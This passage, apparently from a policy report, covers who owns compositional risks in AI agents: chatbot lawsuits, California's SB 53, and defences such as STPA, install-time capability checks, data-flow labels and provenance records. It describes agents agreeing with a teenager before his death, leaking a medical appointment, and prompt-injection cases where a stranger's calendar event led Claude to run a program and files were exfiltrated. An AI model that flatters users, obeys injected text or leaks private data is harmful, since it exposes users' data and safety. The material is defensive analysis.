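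The current chatbot cases mostly concern injuries and deaths. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists ten counts, including negligence, design defect, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation. According to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, the state alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety and did not warn users about self-harm, violence, cognitive decline and addiction. The Florida Attorney General also tries to hold Altman individually responsible for the whole product, alleging that he personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies.

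Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a group of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI and had asked it for information on a wide range of topics. OpenAI said it was cooperating, took their concerns seriously and intended "to engage constructively with their offices".

Florida's claims are allegations, not court findings. States can also sue under consumer protection law, where they may not need to prove that a particular feature injured anyone, so a state's win might not settle who is responsible for a dangerous combination of features.

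*Raine v. OpenAI*, a private case filed in 2025, addresses combined features more directly. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide blamed several features of ChatGPT together, including its memory, its humanlike manner and its tendency to agree. OpenAI denied that it had caused the death and argued that the teenager had misused the product. The parents' approach suits compositional harms because a design claim can be about the whole product, so they need not show that a single feature, such as memory, is defective in itself.

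In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her son, who had used the chatbot app Character.AI. In May 2025, before any trial, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A company could use that distinction to argue that a flattering or dangerous answer is speech, while a missing safeguard around it is a matter of design.

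The judge also let the mother pursue Google as a component maker, based on the allegation that it helped build the technology behind the app. Under the usual American rule, the maker of a sound component is not liable for what others build with it unless it substantially helped integrate it. A model developer that only sells access would therefore be in a stronger position than one whose engineers helped a customer connect the model to its tools. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or Google was responsible.

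### California's law on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with disclosure rather than compensation. It applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days of making it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

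Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and injuries caused by loss of control over a model or by theft of its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). A leak like the one through Claude's Files API would not qualify.

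Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of several listed ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

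This exclusion keeps developers from being responsible for every program that contains their model, but it could become the main dispute after a large compositional failure. If an office assistant copied an attacker's instructions between firms and corrupted their records, its developer might blame the connector that gave it access. The state could answer that the connector changed the records only on the model's commands.

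## Ways to find compositional risks and give them an owner

California's law, like the EU's, places its duties on companies. Someone inside the company still has to notice that two features are dangerous together, and the people who build those features often work in different teams.

### What developers of agents report

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams who had all worked on reducing the risks of agents. The developers talked about their own products, ranked five risks, and mapped the causes and consequences of one risk they had tried to control.

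Eight of them raised unclear accountability as a concern. One described their product as "a multi-agent system built by different teams and aggregated", which made it hard to work out who was responsible when an action failed. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their role. In one case, an agent depended on a tool with a known vulnerability, but the team that owned the tool had other priorities, so the agent's developers had to look for a workaround.

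They also disagreed about whether users are to blame when an agent fails. One developer called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and thought the worker was to blame if it worked badly. Another wanted to keep the agent's failures separate from the employee's, because nobody should lose a job over an agent's mistake. Vendors and security researchers have had the same argument in public, but here the people disagreeing build agents for one company.

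The counts include only developers who brought up a subject, so the other 27 did not necessarily find accountability clear. The sample is also limited to one company and to people with experience of these risks. Teams that have never thought about them may well be worse off.

Nine developers said that agents were too new for their organisations to have established practices, expertise or clear responsibilities, so they relied on their own judgement. Twenty-two said controls added engineering costs, and 12 said controls made the agent less capable. A method for finding compositional risks therefore has to work across teams and be worth the time it takes from people with deadlines.

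### Working back from a loss to a rule

Engineers in fields such as aviation and self-driving vehicles analyze hazards with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It starts with an unacceptable loss and works back to the interactions that could cause it, including those between parts that all function correctly. An analysis limited to how each part might break would miss the calendar leak.

Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to agents. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to her colleagues. This happens without an attacker and with every tool working as intended.

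The analysts begin by listing everyone the agent could affect and what each person values. They use these values to identify possible losses. For example, the user values privacy, so disclosing private information is a loss. The analysts then identify the behaviour that could cause each loss, choose the losses worth preventing, and write requirements. Software can't check a requirement such as "leave out private reasons", so the analysts finally turn it into a rule about tool calls. In the example, an event's details are private from everyone who isn't attending it, and no email may contain anything private from its recipient.

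The same steps work for the invented calendar assistant that leaked an employee's past chats.

| Step | Result for the calendar assistant |
|---|---|
| People affected | The employee, her employer and anyone she discussed in her chats |
| Value | Past chats stay private |
| Loss | A stranger receives them |
| Unsafe interaction | The assistant looks up past chats and puts them in an email to someone she didn't choose |
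| Requirement | Past chats leave the assistant only when she has decided who should get them |
| Enforceable rule | Before every email, block the call if the message may draw on past chats and she has not approved both the text and the recipient |

The rule doesn't mention the stranger's instructions, so the software that enforces it doesn't have to recognise them. The rule would also stop the email if the model made an innocent mistake.

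STPA can expose conflicts between requirements too. Doshi and colleagues require their agent to email every attendee after it changes an event, because attendees value prompt notice. But a stranger who sends an invitation is also an attendee of that event. If the calendar assistant had the same requirement, its makers couldn't ban all email to strangers. They would have to let the assistant email him about changes to the event and keep everything else out of the message.

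Each of the method's rules for such cases blocks an action, requires it, allows it without asking, or makes the user confirm it. The user would be asked only when an email might cause a loss, which should happen less often than if she had to approve every tool call.

Doshi and colleagues showed this in a formal model, not in a working product. They described the tools and rules in Alloy, a modelling language whose software checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the search quickly found a sequence that leaked private data into an email. With the rules, it found no violation, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants. The researchers did not build the software that would intercept real tool calls, or test how many dangerous interactions the process finds and how often it interrupts people, leaving both for later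 work.

The proof also assumes that every piece of data carries the right label. Doshi and colleagues propose that MCP require connectors to declare what they can do, whether their data is confidential and whether their output is trustworthy. A company can probably rely on its own connectors' labels, but somebody would have to check the labels in an open marketplace.

A more basic limitation is that analysts can only prevent losses they think of. A calendar team that doesn't know about the memory feature won't list a leak of old chats as a possible loss, so whoever ships the features together should own the analysis. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with a narrow job because they consider general-purpose agents too broad for precise safety requirements. This seriously limits the method's use for products like Claude Desktop, where customers keep adding tools.

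### Checking the whole set when something changes

A set-level check deals with tools that customers add later. Wang and colleagues, who measured risky pairs of skills on ClawHub, propose one that runs at each installation. Let U be the capabilities of everything already installed and N those of the new skill. The check looks for any forbidden combination F such that

F ⊆ U ∪ N, but F ⊄ U

The new skill completes a combination that was incomplete before. The check blocks the installation if the researchers rate the combination critical, and otherwise warns the user. It can also show which installed skill supplies the other part and which text or code led to the match.

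The check takes less than a millisecond of computing time per installation. It takes more of people's time, because only about 18% of the matches in Wang and colleagues' audit were real risks. For critical combinations, weighted by how often each occurred, the figure was about 24%. At that rate, a strict gate would raise roughly three false alarms for each real one, although this estimate rests on only 100 audited examples. The team did not test how users would react.

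Another weakness of the formula is that once the installed skills complete a forbidden combination, the check never reports that combination again. More than half of the skills in the study each completed one alone. A user who accepts a single skill that reads files and connects to the internet would get no data exfiltration warning about anything she adds later.

The check would also need to cover text from strangers, as the Claude Desktop Extensions attack shows. In that attack, a calendar event from a stranger led Claude to run a program through Desktop Commander. Wang and colleagues' patterns leave out strangers' text, so they would not identify the danger the calendar added. With a rule against combining such text with the power to start programs, Claude Desktop could have warned the user when she installed the second tool. Anthropic could have run this check because it made the application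 and ran the marketplace.

Anthropic itself added the last capability needed for the Files API leak when it let Claude's code make network requests. A check at that point would have considered the outgoing connection together with a stranger's document and private chats. It would have caught the risk only if the product team had listed the upload function available at the approved address. A complete inventory must also include what the host program does on its own, which is the concern behind Marzouk's "Secure for AI".

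OpenAI's guide for businesses, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), recommends testing capabilities both alone and in combination. It warns that an update may let a read-only connector change data, so testing has to cover updates as well as installations. OpenAI offers no measurements of how well this works and leaves much of the testing to the customer.

Some developers already apply such rules. Lee and colleagues interviewed one who worked on an agent that never used a confidential sales database together with Google Search. The ban is easy to enforce, but it also stops the agent from looking up public facts while it works on sales figures.

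### Following the data

Data-flow rules are more selective than banning two tools from the same session, because they track where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give each piece of data a label with two parts: R, the set of people allowed to read it, and t, its level of trust. When an agent has read two pieces, the label for the session becomes

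(R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

Only people allowed to read both pieces may receive the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the worse of the two.

For the calendar assistant, the past chats have the label ({user}, trusted), and the stranger's invitation has ({user, stranger}, suspicious). After reading both, the assistant has the label ({user}, suspicious). The software now blocks any email to the stranger because he isn't in the set of readers. If the policy also allows only trusted text to start a program, the same label prevents the Claude Desktop attack. Neither check requires judging whether the invitation sounds hostile.

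The check has to cover what a tool is about to read as well as what the agent has already read. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that opens a confidential ledger and emails it in one call. Software that checked only the label before the call would allow it and detect the confidential data only after the email was sent.

The main drawback is that labels can only become stricter. Once the calendar assistant has read one outside invitation, it can't start a program for the rest of the session, even if the user asks it to. To get around this, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built FIDES, which hides risky text from the main model. A separate model without tools can read the text and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. Kravchenko and colleagues let the agent send a disposable copy of itself to read the text and return only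 a few permitted values. They also let an authorised person or program approve one exact action without relaxing the rules for anything else.

The fixed format limits what a stranger can do, but he could still make the copy return a false value, such as "minor" for an urgent problem.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injection attacks. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack in the set. Using GPT-4o, it also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when policies were enforced. Hiding text itself reduced task completion. With the policies switched off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent.

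Later results vary much more. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that writes a plan before acting, and software that can reject the plan if it breaks a data-flow rule. The AgentDojo figures below come from *SPA*, and the others come from Kravchenko and colleagues, who used 20 simulated business tasks called Bench-Corp.

| Test and configuration | Tasks completed without data-flow rules | Tasks completed with them | Successful attacks without rules | Successful attacks with them |
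|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo, plan names exact tools | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, plan in general terms | 14.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bench-Corp, with ways to recover from a block | 90.0–92.5% | 88.0–90.0% | 30.0–39.5% | 0.0% |
| Bench-Corp, no disposable copies (one model) | Not given | 56.5% | Not given | 0.0% |
| Bench-Corp, no suggested remedies (one model) | Not given | 35.0% | Not given | 0.0% |

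In the AgentDojo test with exact tools, the rules reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half, though the attacks they prevented almost never succeeded even without the rules. Kravchenko and colleagues avoided AgentDojo because current models resist its standard attacks without added protection. On Bench-Corp, where attacks often succeeded against unprotected agents, the rules lowered task completion by only a few percentage points as long as the agent had a way to recover from a block. Without a way to recover, the agent stayed safe but failed at much of its work.

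The favourable result needs some caution because the researchers repeated a small number of task designs many times, wrote accurate rules for those tasks, and assumed that every tool's label was right. They also tested two configurations of FIDES that lacked rules for some of what the tasks tested, such as which exact person may receive a document. These configurations let between 26% and 35% of Bench-Corp attacks succeed. Data-flow software protects only the flows that somebody has thought to restrict, so it needs an analysis like STPA first.

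Data-flow rules also take up the user's attention when they require approvals. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts how often agents need human approval under these rules. Its system, Prudentia, lets the model see the labels and policies, so it can plan around a block before reaching it. When an agent had to read data before it could choose its next step, Prudentia needed far fewer approvals than FIDES or a basic agent. These counts matter because approval is a weak safeguard, as Anthropic's study of paid testers showed.

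### A limit of two risky properties

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) needs no labels. It lists three properties an agent may have within one session:

- it processes text that an attacker could have written
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent with all three may act only under supervision, which normally means human approval. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta but widened the last property, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes a user's files.

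A product team can choose which property to remove. It could keep outside invitations away from the calendar assistant, cut off its access to private data, or let it email only trusted people unless the user approves the message. An assistant that prepares people for meetings needs private data, so the team would probably choose one of the other two options. Meta also lets an agent change properties during a session, so an agent might browse the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens private files.

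The rule is easy to remember, and a small team can apply it in an afternoon. However, Meta illustrated it with hypothetical agents and published no measurements of how many attacks it prevents or how many tasks agents can no longer complete. When an agent needs all three properties, the protection depends on careful approval, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

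The Claude Desktop user's setup had all three properties, so the rule would have required approval before Desktop Commander ran the stranger's code. The rule might have missed the Files API leak, because Anthropic's engineers believed that the sandbox could reach only safe addresses. A team with that belief might have concluded that Claude could not communicate with the outside, and so passed the product. Counting the properties is useful only if someone has examined every route by which data can leave.

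The rule would also have failed to prevent the leak of a medical appointment in Doshi et al.'s example. The agent had private data and could send email, and those two properties were enough for the leak even though it had read nothing from an attacker. A data-flow rule would have stopped the leak, because the colleagues who received the email were not among the people allowed to know about the appointment.

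### A published table of responsibilities

Someone still has to adopt and maintain these rules. Cloud computing companies commonly publish a division of responsibility, in which the provider secures the buildings and underlying services while the customer secures its data, accounts and settings. Paz proposed a similar agreement for AI tools after the Claude Desktop dispute.

OpenAI has described part of such a division of responsibility. When a provider runs the agent, the provider is usually responsible for securing the service and isolating customers from one another. The customer decides who may use the agent, what data and applications it can reach, and which actions need approval. The customer also remains responsible for any connector it manages, even when the provider's agent calls that connector.

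This is clear about the parts but much less clear about what passes between them. A table that covered compositional risks would need rows for the connections, as in the possible version below for an assistant with add-ons.

| What someone must control | Suggested owner |
|---|---|
| What a connector can do by itself | The connector's author |
| What may pass from one connector to another | The maker of the application that joins them |
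| Where programs in the sandbox can send data | The team that runs the sandbox |
| Which connectors staff may install | The organisation that deploys the assistant |
| Whether one particular action should go ahead | The user, once the application has shown her where the request came from |

The vendor has to publish the table because it knows how its application combines the parts. Only large customers can negotiate changes to the table.

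For Claude Desktop Extensions, this version would have made Anthropic responsible for text that moved from the calendar to Desktop Commander. LayerX could then have reported a failure in something Anthropic had agreed to control. Anthropic might instead have published a table that made users responsible for it. Users would have been no safer, but they could have read about the risk before installing anything, and businesses could have considered it when choosing a product.

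The Files API leak involved no other supplier, so a public table would have changed little. An internal table might have helped if it had named the team responsible for each function the sandbox could reach.

A table can fail because the company that writes it has an interest in assigning difficult rows to someone else. It can also assign a duty to someone who cannot perform it. OpenAI tells businesses to test combinations and keep an inventory, but acknowledges that they may not be able to see some of a provider's infrastructure. Home users have no security staff. It therefore helps to ask, for each row, whether the named owner can see the problem and change it.

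### One place to send reports

A single intake would let a researcher report a leak without first deciding whether the model, the product or a setting caused it. The vendor's staff would make that decision, as OpenAI's do when they move reports between its two bounty programmes. The vendor would also need a rule that nobody may close a report as another team's problem until that team has accepted it. If no team accepts it, a named manager should have to decide who owns it.

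A single intake would have helped most at the start of the Files API case, when Anthropic's bounty programme closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue. The report would have gone to the safety team and stayed open. If that team had replied that the product needed a network control, the report could have gone back to the security engineers without Rehberger having to argue for it.

It might not have led to a faster fix, because the same route still worked in Cowork after Anthropic accepted that such reports were in scope.

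The intake would probably have changed less for Claude Desktop Extensions. Anthropic understood LayerX's report and declined it because of its own threat model, so routing the report differently wouldn't have changed the decision. If the intake had been shared with connector developers, Desktop Commander's developers might at least have learned of the attack and added their own confirmation step.

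Intake staff would also need to rate the severity of the whole chain. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, argue that CVSS is no longer enough to judge harm to an agent's users, because a flaw in one component can cause harm elsewhere in the system. If each team scored only its own feature in the calendar leak, the intake might receive three low scores even though the leak was serious.

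The most likely failure is that a report reaches the right team and the team doesn't act on it. The IBM developer with the vulnerable tool already knew which team owned it. An intake needs deadlines and someone senior enough to overrule a team's priorities. When a risk spans companies, there may be no such person, and confidentiality rules can stop one vendor from sharing details with another. A busy intake might also receive many poor reports, as Google's open-source programme did.

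### Records that trace an action to a party

A provenance record shows which text prompted an action, which tool carried it out, who supplied that tool and who gave permission. OpenAI recommends that businesses record at least the person and agent behind each task, the tool and destination, any approvals, and the result.

Collecting such records is practical, at least in a test setting. Ghosh and colleagues, from NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, published 10,796 of them from an AI research assistant, each with the inputs, outputs and tool calls of one complete run. There is also demand for such records. Sixteen of the developers Lee and colleagues interviewed raised the problem of actions that nobody could explain or trace.

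Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to go further and calculate each party's responsibility. They start with a party's causal contribution, κ:

κ = Pr(harm) − Pr(harm if that party's part were removed or neutralised)

Suppose three companies supplied the calendar, memory and email features, and the stranger's attack was certain to work. Removing any one feature would have prevented the leak, so each company has a κ of 1 − 0 = 1. The contributions add up to 3, although there was only one leak. Hu and colleagues therefore scale the companies' shares so that they total 1 together with any remainder assigned to institutions, such as those that set standards or certify products. A company gets a share only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If all three could have foreseen it and there is no remainder, each is responsible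 for a third.

For a purely compositional harm, the causal measurement can't show which company is more responsible, so responsibility depends on what each should have foreseen. The calendar's author might have known nothing about the memory feature, while the company that joined the features knew about all of them. People would still have to argue about what each company should have foreseen, as they do in court, but the record would give them better evidence.

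In experiments they call preliminary, Hu and colleagues trained software to read the records of unfinished tasks on four benchmarks and predict which tasks would fail. It did much better than chance, but it did not identify who caused the failures. In their web-browsing example, they interpreted the record themselves and held the skill's developer responsible for a badly aimed search and the platform's operator responsible for a detour to an outside search engine.

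The maker of the application that joins the tools has to keep the record, since no connector's author can see the whole chain. In the Claude Desktop case, that would have been Anthropic. A record would have shown that the command came from a calendar event, who created the event, and when the user had last given Desktop Commander permission. It would not have stopped the program, but LayerX and Anthropic, who disagreed about the importance of the missing prompt, could have used it to see what the user had approved and for which task.

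In the Files API case, the useful log entry would have shown whether the account using Claude was also the one receiving the file. Anthropic's servers could not recognise Cowork's uploads, so the sandbox would have had to log this. With that record, Anthropic could have searched for earlier thefts and told any victims. Its eventual fix made much the same check before the upload instead of after it.

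Records also create risks. A full record of the calendar leak would contain the private chats, giving a thief another copy to steal. OpenAI advises companies to remove or minimise sensitive content, but an investigator may need the missing text. On a home computer, a program like the one LayerX demonstrated could alter or delete the record, because it has all the user's privileges. The cost of record-keeping may also favour large companies. Hu and colleagues reject this objection, arguing that a lack of trust holds agents back and that provenance would help to build trust. Their argument is plausible for a bank or a hospital, where clients already ask for such records, but less plausible for a volunteer who maintains a free connector.
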